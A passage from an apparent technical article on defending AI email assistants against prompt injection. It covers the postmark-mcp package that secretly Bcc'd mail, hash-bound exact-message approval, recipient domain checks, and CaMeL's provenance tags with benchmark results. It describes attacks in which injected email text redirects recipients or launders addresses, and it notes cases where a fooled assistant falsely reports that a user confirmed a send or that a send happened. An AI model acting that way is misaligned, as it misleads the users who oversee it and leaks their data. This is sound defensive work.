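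Anthropic's data gives this some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently push back when a request is about something they care about. But a programmer may reject a plan simply because she prefers a different approach, so the gap does not prove that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

In 2023, Willison considered a version of this idea in which the system learns which actions are risky and approves the rest automatically. It made him "very nervous", because attackers look for the cases that a statistical model gets wrong. His worry applies directly to Auto mode, but much less to a fixed rule such as "ask if any recipient is outside the organisation". Even an attacker who knows that rule cannot make their own address count as internal by rewording the email.

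The choice of rule depends on which harm matters most. Suppose an assistant sends 40 emails a day for its user: 30 to colleagues, 8 to outsiders she has written to before and 2 to new addresses. She would get 40 approval requests a day if every email needed approval, 10 if only external emails did, and 2 if only emails to new addresses did. Under the new-address rule, she would still get a request before the assistant sent her tax documents to an attacker's new address, but not if the attacker had taken over the mailbox of a supplier she already writes to. The external rule covers both cases, but neither rule covers a false message to a colleague.

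The unreviewed messages therefore need their own limits. Ordinary software can require approval for any internal message that has an attachment, goes to more than a few people or includes a recipient whose address came from a received email. It can also limit the rest to fixed wording, such as an acknowledgement or a proposed meeting time. Each added condition brings back some approval requests. Under a new-address rule, a salesperson who writes to strangers all day would get so many requests that the original problem would return.

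Anthropic describes settings for Claude's Gmail connector that vary by mode and tool, but not by recipient. A user can require approval for forwarding and allow replies without it, which is a reasonable start because forwarding is an easy way to leak a whole message. But a reply sent without approval can still go to an address an attacker chose. A firm that wants approval to depend on the recipient has to put that rule in its own send gateway and leave Claude with only the drafting tool.

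## The postmark-mcp package: why approval must cover the exact message

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI assistants, began sending a blind copy of every message to an outside address. It added the extra recipient after the model had made its request, so a user who read and approved each request would have noticed nothing. To catch a change like this, a person has to approve the finished message, and software has to check that the message being sent is the one they approved.

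### How the package copied every email

Companies use the Postmark service to send automatic email, such as password resets and invoices. Postmark had released an experimental MCP server that let AI assistants send mail through a Postmark account. The code was on GitHub, but Postmark had not published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Someone else uploaded a copy there under the same name, postmark-mcp.

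The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to September 15 and version 1.0.16, the first harmful one, to September 17. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, found that this version added one line of code, which sent a Bcc of every email to an address that Koi linked to the package's developer. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected.

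Koi reported its discovery on September 25, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). That was about eight days after the harmful version came out. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies that people had already installed would keep sending the extra emails until they removed them.

Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails daily. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, and automated copying of the registry can inflate such figures. Koi also sells a product that screens packages, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look large. Koi's warning that a tool can earn trust for months before turning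 malicious is reasonable in general, but this package turned malicious two days after the upload. Users probably trusted it because of Postmark's name.

This attacker had more power than one who can only send mail to the user, because they wrote the code that carries out tool calls and did not need to fool the model. But the incident exposes a weakness in approval that matters for injected instructions too, because a fooled drafter may also be able to change a message after the user has approved it.

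### What an approver would have seen

Suppose an assistant had used this package to answer the supplier about invoice 4471, and the AI application had paused for approval before each send. The model would have issued a sendEmail call. According to Postmark's documentation for the official server, that call has fields for the recipient, the subject, a plain-text body and, optionally, an HTML body, a sender and a tag, but none for blind copies. Koi says the attacker copied the official code and added the Bcc line, so calls to the copy probably had the same fields.

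The user would have seen the supplier's address and a correct answer, and approved the email. The package would have added the extra recipient only after that, when it turned the call into a request to Postmark. Postmark would have delivered both copies, as requested. In the official version, the tool's reply to the model contains only a message ID, the To address and the subject, so the reply would not have revealed the extra copy to the model either.

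Legitimate tools also alter messages at this stage. Postmark's official server fills in a default sender if the model leaves one out, and turns on open and link tracking for every email. Link tracking usually replaces each link with one that passes through the provider's server. Neither setting appears in the model's tool call.

Postmark has since labelled its server's tools to show, for example, which only read data and which are destructive, so that an AI application can pause and ask the user before a real send. The labels would not have exposed the Bcc, because the user would still have seen the model's tool call, not the email the server sent. A malicious copy of the server could also carry any labels its developer chose.

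The extra recipient appeared in the request that reached Postmark, which is why Koi and Postmark told users to search their email logs, but by then the messages had been sent. A send gateway between the package and Postmark could have caught the extra recipient in time, as long as the package did not hold the Postmark token, which would have let it bypass the gateway.

### Exact-message approval, step by step

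The gateway runs the following procedure for each message.

1. It assembles the final message. Anything that changes the content, such as adding a signature, filling in a template or setting a default sender, has to happen now.
2. It writes the sender, every delivery address, the subject, the body and a digest of each attachment in a fixed form. A digest is a hash of a file's contents.
3. It computes a hash of that whole record.
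4. It shows the user the content from which it made the record.
5. If the user approves, it stores an approval that contains the hash, the user's identity and an expiry time. The approval works once.
6. Immediately before sending, it puts the outgoing message in the same fixed form and computes the hash again.
7. It sends the message if the hashes match and the approval is unexpired and unused. Otherwise it refuses. It logs the result either way.

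Let M be the message the user saw, M′ the message about to be sent, and F the function that puts a message in its fixed form. The gateway requires SHA-256(F(M′)) = SHA-256(F(M)). SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

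The fixed form has to be unambiguous. If software just joined the subject and body, "Invoice 4471" followed by "paid" would produce the same text as "Invoice" followed by " 4471paid". Recording the length of each field prevents this. The order of the delivery addresses doesn't affect who gets the email, so the gateway can sort them. It should not change capitalization before the @ sign, because the mail delivery standard lets the receiving server distinguish uppercase from lowercase letters there.

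The record also needs some fields that people rarely look at, such as Reply-To, which determines where the supplier's answer will go. If the message has both a plain-text and an HTML body, the record needs both, since recipients may see either one. It should also include options the gateway passes to the email provider, such as link tracking.

A developer could instead hash the complete message in the format used for transmission, plus the delivery addresses. This makes it harder to leave out a field by mistake. But mail libraries often generate a new date, identifier or internal separators each time they build a message, so rebuilding it after approval would change the hash even if the text was identical. The gateway therefore has to store the built message and send exactly those bytes.

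The protection comes from the approval record, which only the gateway should be able to write. A hash alone does not prove approval, because the drafter can compute the correct hash of a malicious message as easily as the gateway can.

The gateway must check and send the same copy of the message, so it should load the message only once. If it checks a stored draft and then has the email service send whatever is in the drafts folder, another program could replace the draft in between.

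The gateway should also mark the approval as used before sending the message. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check, and the supplier would get the email twice. If the connection fails partway through, it may be unclear whether the message went out, so the gateway should check the provider's records before prompting the user to approve another attempt.

The log should record the hash, the approver, the time, the delivery addresses and the provider's message ID. It doesn't need the message body, and storing it would create a second collection of private mail to protect.

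### A changed recipient and a replaced attachment

For the reply about invoice 4471, the record might contain:

```
From:        accounts@firm.example
Reply-To:    none
Deliver to:  billing@supplier.example
Subject:     Re: Invoice 4471
Body:        We paid invoice 4471 on March 3. Here is the
             bank's confirmation.
Attachment:  confirmation.pdf, digest starting 5d0c
```

Suppose the hash of this record starts with 9b41. The user reads the message, opens the PDF and approves at 10:02. The approval lasts ten minutes.

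| What happens after approval | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | The hash still starts with 9b41 | It sends the message and marks the approval as used |
| A program adds a Bcc address | A second delivery address, and so a different hash | It refuses |
| A program replaces the PDF with a full bank statement under the same filename | A different attachment digest, and so a different hash | It refuses |
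| The user corrects "March 3" to "March 4" | A different body, and so a different hash | It asks for approval of the new version |
| The drafter submits the same message again at 10:05 | A matching hash but a used approval | It refuses |
| The first attempt to send comes at 10:20 | A matching hash but an expired approval | It asks again |

The Bcc case is the one from postmark-mcp. The gateway catches it because the record contains the delivery addresses, not just the visible headers.

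In the attachment case, the filename, subject and body stay the same, but the new file has a different digest, which changes the record and therefore the hash. A gateway that recorded only filenames would send the supplier the firm's bank statement.

The hash shows that something has changed but not what. If the gateway briefly keeps the approved record, it can show the user the difference, such as "one blind-copy recipient added". That is much more useful than a general error message, which might lead the user to approve the message again.

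The expiry time limits how long an approved message can wait while circumstances change. At 10:02 the user may be right that the firm has paid, but the bank could return the payment that afternoon. Ten minutes is a reasonable limit when someone clicks "approve and send", but a message scheduled for the next morning needs a longer one.

### Why approving a Gmail draft's identifier is weaker

A simpler design stores the message as a draft and records that the user approved draft number 123. In Gmail, that approval doesn't identify any particular message.

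Google's *Create and send draft emails* describes a draft as a container with a stable ID. An app cannot edit the message inside, but it can replace it. Gmail then destroys the old message and puts the new one, which has a new ID, in the same container. A user could therefore approve draft 123 when it contains the reply to the supplier, and the gateway could later send draft 123 with a different message inside.

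An app can even replace a draft's content in the request that tells Gmail to send it. Gmail then sends the new message under the old draft's ID. Checking the stored draft just before sending would miss this change if another program could supply the contents of the send request.

Recording the ID of the message inside the draft is better, because that ID changes with each replacement, which lets the gateway detect an edit. But a matching ID doesn't prove that the user saw the whole message, and another program could still replace the draft between the check and the send.

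A Gmail gateway can avoid these problems by fetching the draft in raw format, which contains the complete current message, and building the record and the approval screen from that copy. When the user approves, the gateway checks its copy against the approval and includes that copy in the send request, so later changes to the stored draft have no effect. The gateway must read the To, Cc and Bcc headers because Gmail delivers to the addresses in all three, according to Google's reference page for the send method.

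Outlook drafts, which also stay editable, need the same care.

### What the approval screen should show

The hash guarantees only that the message has not changed since approval. Whether the user approved the right message depends largely on the screen.

The approval screen should list recipients first, with full addresses, because anyone can attach a display name such as "Supplier Billing" to any address. It should show blind copies as prominently as other recipients and mark every external recipient. If the message is going to 30 people, the screen should show all 30, or at least all the external ones, because "and 27 others" could hide the address the user most needs to see.

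The user also needs to see the whole body that the recipient will get. A reply often includes a quoted thread that mail programs collapse, and the thread may contain remarks the firm never meant the supplier to read. The screen should show the thread in full, or the gateway should remove it before assembling the message. When a message has both plain-text and HTML bodies, the gateway can generate the plain text from the HTML so that the user has only one version to check.

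A link can display one address and lead to another, so the screen should show the actual destination next to the link text. If the email provider will replace links for tracking, the screen should show this, or the gateway should turn tracking off. The list of destinations should also include images that load from an outside server.

The user must be able to open each attachment, and the viewer must load the exact file whose digest is in the record. A filename and a thumbnail of the first page are not enough, since a spreadsheet can have hidden sheets and a 40-page PDF can include one wrong page. The gateway should refuse to send a file that it cannot display, or at least warn the user that nobody has checked it.

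The screen must not replace the message with a summary written by the model. The model has processed the supplier's email, so an instruction injected there could make it write "confirms payment of invoice 4471" for a message that also includes the firm's account balance. Showing the summary next to the full message is less dangerous, but a busy user may still read only the summary. The gateway's flags are safer because they follow fixed rules.

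### The payment rule behind the same idea

European banks have used a similar approval for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for authenticating online payments. Approving a payment generates an authentication code. Under Article 5, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so it becomes invalid if either changes. Under Article 4, the bank may accept the code only once, and nobody should be able to forge it.

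Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information it displays on screen throughout the process. Without that protection, malicious software could show the customer a €50 payment to the electricity company while asking the bank for a code for €5,000 to someone else. The same risk is a reason for an email gateway to build its approval screen from the record it hashes.

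The comparison has limits. A customer approving a payment has to check only the amount and payee, which fit on a phone screen. Any sentence or attachment in an email can cause harm, so the approval has to cover more and the person has more to read. Even with payments, the rule does not stop a fraudster who persuades the customer to approve a transfer to the fraudster's account, because the amount and payee match what the customer agreed to.

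The regulation's rule for batches is also too loose for email. When a payer approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the list of payees, so moving €100 from one payee to another within the batch would not necessarily invalidate it. If a user approves 20 emails at once, the gateway should hash each message separately and tie each recipient to the text that person will get. Otherwise a program could swap two customers' letters without changing the batch's overall contents.

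Banks may skip full authentication for some payments, and similar exemptions could help reduce the number of email approvals. One exemption covers payments of up to €30, as long as those made since the last authentication stay within a limit of either €100 in total or five payments. Another covers payments to people or businesses on a list of trusted beneficiaries, but the customer must authenticate to create or change that list. An email gateway could let a few routine internal messages through before asking for approval again, and require approval for any addition to its list of allowed recipients.

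The EU is replacing the wider payment law. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected that banks would have to comply with the new regulation in the first half of 2028.

### Approve, edit and reject in agent frameworks

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, and OpenAI both include a pause for approval in their agent frameworks, so developers don't have to write one themselves. But unless the developer extends it, the approval covers only the tool call, as in the postmark-mcp example.

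In the approval system described in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer lists the tools that need review. When the model calls one of them, the software saves the agent's state and shows a reviewer the tool's name and arguments. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it or respond in place of the tool. LangChain's example of approval is sending an email draft "exactly as written", but the software guarantees only that the tool receives the original arguments, and postmark-mcp would have received them too.

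An edited email is a new message, so the gateway should assemble it and show it to the user again before sending. LangChain gives the example of changing a recipient before an email goes out. If the user changes the recipient from a colleague to the supplier, a quoted internal discussion that was harmless in the first version may become a leak. LangChain also warns that large edits may lead the model to run the tool more than once. With exact-message approval, a repeated call cannot reuse the first approval.

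When a user rejects a call, the model receives a message that the call did not run, but a response reaches the model as a successful result. LangChain therefore advises against using a response to refuse an action. If a user typed "don't send this" as a response, the email would stay unsent, but the model might report that it had sent it.

By default, LangChain groups the tool calls that need review in one turn and matches the reviewer's decisions to them by order. An application that displayed two emails in a different order could send the one the user rejected. For new agents, LangChain now recommends a newer mode that gives each call its own identifier and decision. This prevents the mix-up, but the identifier still refers to a tool call rather than a finished message.

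Rules about when to ask for approval carry a less obvious risk. LangChain lets a developer write a condition so that only some calls pause, and the software checks the condition again after the reviewer answers. If the condition no longer applies, the software ignores the answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a developer might pause only emails to recipients who aren't in the address book. If the user rejects an email to a stranger, but another program has meanwhile added the stranger to the address book, the email is sent anyway. LangChain tells developers that the condition must give the same result each time for the same call, so it should depend only on the call's arguments.

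OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar process, in which the agent pauses and later resumes from a saved state. An application can store that state for a long time, and the model, prompts or tool definitions may change before someone answers, so OpenAI recommends saving a version marker with the state. OpenAI presents this as compatibility advice, but it also matters for security. If a developer had updated postmark-mcp to version 1.0.16 while an email waited for approval, the same approved arguments would have produced a message with an extra recipient.

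OpenAI also has an option to approve every further call to the same tool for the rest of the run. This may be fine for looking up the weather. For a send tool, one click on a harmless email would also approve later emails to any address, so an email assistant should not offer this option.

A developer can still use these frameworks for exact-message approval by dividing sending into two tools. The first passes the model's text and recipients to the gateway, which assembles the message and returns an identifier for that fixed version. The second sends that version through the gateway, and the framework pauses for approval before running it. LangChain lets the developer supply a function that writes the description shown to the reviewer, so ordinary code can show the gateway's record of the message instead of only the tool's arguments. The gateway still has to store the approval and check the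 hash itself, because the framework runs alongside the model and its tools.

### What exact-message approval cannot prevent

The procedure depends on a trustworthy gateway. A malicious gateway could show the user one message, record that message's hash and send a different one. If the firm had used postmark-mcp itself as the gateway, the attacker could have left the approval screen untouched and added the Bcc after the final check.

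The gateway should therefore be a small program that changes rarely. The firm should fix the exact version of every package it uses and review each update before installing it. Someone who had fixed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line automatically. Postmark did something similar when it rebuilt its official server, which now relies on three outside packages, each fixed to an exact version. These measures reduce the code the firm has to trust, but it must still trust what remains and the computer that displays the approval screen.

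The gateway's check also ends when the email provider accepts the message. The provider may then add a footer or rewrite links. An address such as team@supplier.example may deliver to 50 people, and the supplier can change that list at any time. If the email links to a shared document instead of attaching it, the hash covers only the link, and anyone with edit access can change the document after the user approves. Attaching a fixed copy is safer for sensitive material.

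Exact-message approval would have stopped the hidden Bcc, but a user could still approve a harmful message after seeing an unfamiliar address and assuming it belonged to the supplier's accountant. Most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command even though the software had shown them that exact command.

Much of the mail sent through Postmark is also unsuitable for individual approval. A website that sends thousands of password resets a day cannot have a person read each one, and customers would not want to wait. A fixed rule can check these messages better. The gateway can accept only the approved template, take the recipient's address from the customer's account, and refuse any other delivery address, including blind-copy addresses.

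## CaMeL and a Proton Mail server: limiting who can receive a message

Software can limit where a message goes even when the person approving it isn't paying attention. The simplest limit is a list of approved domains, which the send gateway checks before sending a message. Stricter rules also depend on where the assistant got each address. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, and a server that connects AI assistants to Proton Mail both have such rules, but they accept different addresses.

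### Checking recipients against a domain list

Email addresses are complicated enough that a careless recipient-domain restriction lets messages go to the wrong people. The gateway can check each recipient's domain in six steps.

1. It collects every delivery address from To, Cc and Bcc.
2. It parses the addresses with the same library that will later deliver the message.
3. It takes the domain of each address and puts it in a standard form.
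4. It compares each domain with the list and accepts only an exact match. A subdomain passes only if the list has an explicit rule for it.
5. It replaces each group address with the group's members and checks them in the same way.
6. If any recipient fails, it refuses the whole message or asks the user.

The choice of library matters because a recipient field can contain display names, quotation marks and comments as well as addresses, and two libraries may read an unusual field differently. The checker could find an address at the supplier while the delivery software sends the message somewhere else. It is safer still for the gateway to rebuild the recipient fields from the addresses it parsed and refuse any field that does not parse cleanly.

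To put domains in a standard form, the gateway should first convert them to lowercase, since Supplier.Example and supplier.example are the same domain. Domains can also contain letters from other alphabets, and each such name has an equivalent in plain Latin characters that begins with "xn--". The gateway should compare those equivalents, so that a name with a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" doesn't match the all-Latin name, even though a person could not see the difference on screen.

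Developers sometimes check only whether an address ends with the approved domain, such as supplier.example. That check also accepts notsupplier.example, which anyone could register. Subdomains need their own rule because another company may run them, such as one that sends the supplier's newsletters.

Let R be the set of individual addresses left after the gateway has expanded every group, d(r) the standardised domain of address r, A the set of approved domains, and P the set of domains whose subdomains the firm also approves. The gateway sends only if, for every r in R, d(r) is in A or ends with a dot followed by a member of P. The dot distinguishes mail.supplier.example, a subdomain of supplier.example, from notsupplier.example, which is a different domain. The condition also holds when R is empty, so the gateway needs a separate check that refuses to send if it finds no recipients, which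 usually means that the parsing went wrong.

Suppose the firm approves the domains firm.example and supplier.example, but not their subdomains. The user asks the assistant to reply to the supplier about invoice 4471 and copy her colleagues. The draft has four recipients.

| Recipient | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| billing@supplier.example | An exact match | Passes |
| dana@FIRM.example | An exact match once the domain is in lowercase | Passes |
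| accounts@suppller.example | A different domain, with an "l" where the supplier has an "i" | Fails |
| invoices-team@firm.example | A group with four members, one of them at studio.example | Fails |

The group address would have passed without the fifth step, because it belongs to the firm's own domain. Its outside member may be a freelancer whom a colleague added for good reasons a year ago, and nobody writing to the group would think of her. Groups can also contain other groups, so the gateway has to expand nested groups until only individual mailboxes remain. If it cannot read a membership list, it should treat the group as having failed the check.

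The gateway should name the two failed addresses and give the reason for each, rather than silently drop them and send the message to the rest. If it dropped them, the user would believe that everyone had received the message, and the message would no longer be the one she approved. For the lookalike, the gateway should also show the approved domain beside the false one and report where the address came from, because a near copy of a supplier's domain in a received email is more likely to be fraud than a typing error.

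### A second barrier in Gmail or Exchange

A gateway can have bugs, and other code may obtain a token that allows sending. A restriction in the mail service itself still applies in both cases.

Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* describes a Gmail setting called Restrict delivery. An administrator lists the addresses or domains that a part of the organisation may email, and messages from that part to anyone else bounce.

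The setting also applies to incoming mail, so its users can receive messages only from the listed addresses and domains. That suits Google's example, a school that wants students to write only to staff and each other. It would be useless for a sales inbox, which has to receive mail from strangers. A firm could avoid this problem by giving the gateway its own sending account and restricting only that account, but then the supplier would get a reply from an unfamiliar address.

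Google warns that people who can post to Google Groups might be able to bypass the restriction, so the outside member of a group may be a problem here too. A change to the setting may not take effect for up to 24 hours, so if a supplier reports that someone has broken into its mail system, the firm should remove the supplier's domain from the gateway's list first.

In Microsoft Exchange, an administrator can set up a similar barrier with mail flow rules, which can reject messages based on the sender and the recipient's domain. Such a rule can apply only to outgoing mail, so it suits an inbox that must still accept mail from strangers.

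But if the assistant and the user send from the same mailbox, neither service can tell their messages apart. The restriction then applies to the user too, and a firm that wants its staff to be able to write to anyone must make the list so long that it offers little protection. The restriction works best for an assistant with a narrow job and its own account.

### Why a fixed plan does not fix the recipient

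A domain list doesn't show which approved recipient is the right one for a message. If two competing customers are both on the list, the assistant can send one customer's prices to the other. A provenance rule adds the missing information by basing the decision on who supplied the address.

Limiting who can receive a message is easiest when the user names the recipient in the request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. In the paper's example, the user asks the assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the model plans to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another email or redirect this one, because the model chose the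 tool calls and the recipient before it read the entry. The entry can still change the email's contents.

Many requests don't name the recipient. In the same paper's case study of an email assistant, a user asks it to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on vacation. The assistant has to identify them from the mailbox, so the plan can specify that emails will be sent but not who will receive them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can still influence the recipients and the text. For example, if the assistant identified regular collaborators by counting received messages, a stranger could be included by writing every day.

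Willison's dual-model pattern, proposed in 2023, more thoroughly separates planning from reading. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads mail, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, the quarantined model writes it, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model refers to the email and the summary only by their variable names, so it never sees the text of either. Willison allows it to see the quarantined model's output only when software can verify that output, such as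 a category from a fixed list.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and awkward to use. He missed another flaw, which matters especially for email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), in which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The privileged model plans the task correctly and has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from the meeting notes. But if an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there, even though the attacker cannot choose which tool is used.

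### How CaMeL tracks an address

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every piece of data came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees only the request.
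2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the last email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The program needs Bob's address, so the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. Reading the last email is always allowed, but sending requires a trusted recipient. If the address is not one the user's policies already trust, the system can ask her to approve the message.

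Checking the form of the address in step 3 would not have been enough, because an attacker's address has the same form as Bob's. The tag records where the address came from, which the address itself doesn't show. For invoice 4471, "billing@supplier.example" could come from the firm's supplier records or from a Reply-To field in a stranger's message. A domain list would treat the two identically, but a policy based on tags could accept the address from the records and require confirmation for the one from the message.

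CaMeL's tags, called capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data. If a bank statement's tag limits it to the finance team, a policy could stop the assistant from sending it to the supplier, even though the supplier is a trusted recipient. A check of addresses alone would allow the message. But the reply about invoice 4471 has to include the fact, taken from the bank record, that the payment went through, so the firm would need either a policy that allows this disclosure or a person to approve it.

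Someone also has to write those policies and keep them current. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with user fatigue from too many approval requests. Willison praises the design but writes that he is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes end users think about security policies.

CaMeL also checks its policies against one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, notes that CaMeL has no language for rules about a whole run, particularly rules that something must eventually happen. "Tell the user about every message the gateway refused" would be one such rule. The tags restrict only the assistant's actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL does not inspect the assistant's final answer, so a summary can still repeat a hidden instruction to the user.

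### What the protection costs

Most measurements of CaMeL come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. An agent uses simulated tools to carry out tasks in settings that include a bank and a Slack workspace, and the benchmark plants attack text in the data the tools return. Researchers count how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

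The published results for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, cite an early figure from the CaMeL paper of 67% of tasks solved. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports less than half that on the full benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands tested CaMeL only on the banking tasks, using two models, with and without its policy checks.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
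|---|---|---|
| CaMeL paper, as Tallam and Miller cite it | 67% | Not cited |
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 32 of 48 and 34 of 48 (66.7% and 70.8%) | 5 of 622 completed checks |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 18 of 48 with each model (37.5%) | 0 of 588 completed checks |

*SecureClaw* tested CaMeL as a competitor to its own system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. The paper ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may explain some of CaMeL's low score. Garby and colleagues also have a rival system, but their comparison isolates the effect of the policies better because they changed nothing else about CaMeL. With the policies on, CaMeL failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the 48 runs were 16 tasks repeated three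 times.

Some of these tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by making a payment the file describes. A policy that forbids taking the payee from untrusted data makes such a task impossible. A similar policy for email recipients would block a user's request to "send the contract to whoever she names in her message".

The benchmark probably overstates how many tasks an assistant would fail when its user is available. CaMeL can ask for approval when a recipient is not trusted, which would turn some failed tasks into approval requests. Garby and colleagues report a similar fall for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow, and suggested asking the user. This moves the work of checking onto the user, who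 may approve without reading.

Garby and colleagues also separated what the fixed plan achieves from what the policies achieve. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, 97 required a tool call that would never appear in a sensible plan for the user's task, such as a money transfer when the user wants a summary of her transactions. The plan alone generally defeats these attacks. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using calls already in the plan, so the defence has to check their arguments. Similarly, in an email assistant, an injected instruction to forward the inbox is unlikely to succeed when the user asked for a summary, but when she asked for an email to be sent, only a check on the recipient and the content can catch an attack that changes them.

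Even the fixed plan failed twice, both times because the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent then wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, so the plan gave no protection.

CaMeL also performs poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) cites results from another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks. "Deal with this morning's mail" is open-ended in this way, so CaMeL looks better suited to specific requests such as "send Bob the March report". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to systems in which several agents pass work to one another, where a tag is useful only if it stays attached to the address as it moves between agents.

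### When the record of an address is wrong

A provenance rule depends on accurate tags, which are easy to lose. While studying CaMeL's interpreter, Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the result count as trusted. In an email assistant, an untrusted address could lose its tag this way when a program combines it with a display name. They also found that CaMeL did not completely track skipped steps or repeated attempts after an error, so information could leak through both.

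Their own system, Randori, runs on an interpreter whose tracking they have proved correct with a computer-checked proof. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, partly because the planning model can mark some untrusted data as acceptable before reading it. Both failures came from one task, in which the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file said and the attacker had replaced the file. The tracking worked, but it only records where data came from, so it can't detect a false request in a file the user has told the agent to trust.

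Agent-Sentry is designed to track provenance in ordinary agents that do not write their plans as programs. For each tool call, the model must list the source of every argument. Sequeira and colleagues treat the user's contacts and drafts as trusted sources and received emails and attachments as untrusted ones. Software then compares each action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs and checks sensitive values against trusted sources. A second language model judges the doubtful cases.

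An email may already have fooled the model that reports where an address came from. Sequeira and colleagues reduce this risk by checking that a value appears in the source the model gives for it, but they acknowledge that their system still depends partly on the model's report. In their tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. It reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL's policies do, but an attacker can try more than once. If an assistant received 20 injections that would otherwise succeed, and each had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time.

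The list of trusted sources would also need changing for an assistant that writes drafts. It should include only sources that neither the assistant nor a stranger can write to. If an injected instruction puts an attacker's address in a draft, and the assistant later reads the address back from the drafts folder, it will appear to come from a trusted source. The same applies to the address book if the assistant can add contacts.

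### The Proton server's rule about where an address appeared

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a simpler provenance rule in a working product. The product is an MCP server that connects AI assistants to Proton Mail through Proton Bridge, which lets other mail software access a Proton mailbox. The details below come from the maker's own description, dated August 6, 2026, not from an independent test.

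The server records where in the mail each address appeared. The assistant can write to an address that has appeared in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To header, but the server refuses any recipient whose address has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. No parameter of the sending tools overrides this. A user who wants to write to such an address has to add it to a configuration file that the assistant cannot access.

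Considus gives the example of a message that tells the assistant to forward all invoices to an address given in the message. The server would refuse to send them there, however persuasive the message was. The rule should also help when an honest colleague forwards a malicious PDF, because the attacker's address would appear only in the attachment.

But the sender of an email also controls its headers. Under the rule as Considus describes it, a stranger who writes from his own mailbox becomes someone the assistant may send to, because his address is in the From field. The rule therefore doesn't block an instruction to send the invoices to the person who wrote the message. It also allows a Reply-To address for the same reason. CaMeL is stricter because it treats anything taken from a received email, including the headers, as untrusted.

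The looser rule lets the assistant answer a new customer without interrupting the user, which CaMeL's policy would not allow. A compromise would be to trust only addresses the user has written to before, not counting messages the assistant sent on its own. A stranger could not become trusted just by sending mail, but the user would have to approve the first reply to each new person.

Considus supplements the address rule with other limits. The server's "organise" setting separates drafting from sending by giving the assistant tools to file, label and draft, but none of the five that send mail. When the sending tools are present, the server also limits the From address to the user's own addresses, so an injected instruction cannot make mail appear to come from her accountant.

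There is also a confirmation step, but it relies on the assistant to report that the user has confirmed. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a fooled assistant could report a confirmation that never happened. A send gateway that collects approval directly from the user avoids this weakness.

### Approved recipients and harmful messages

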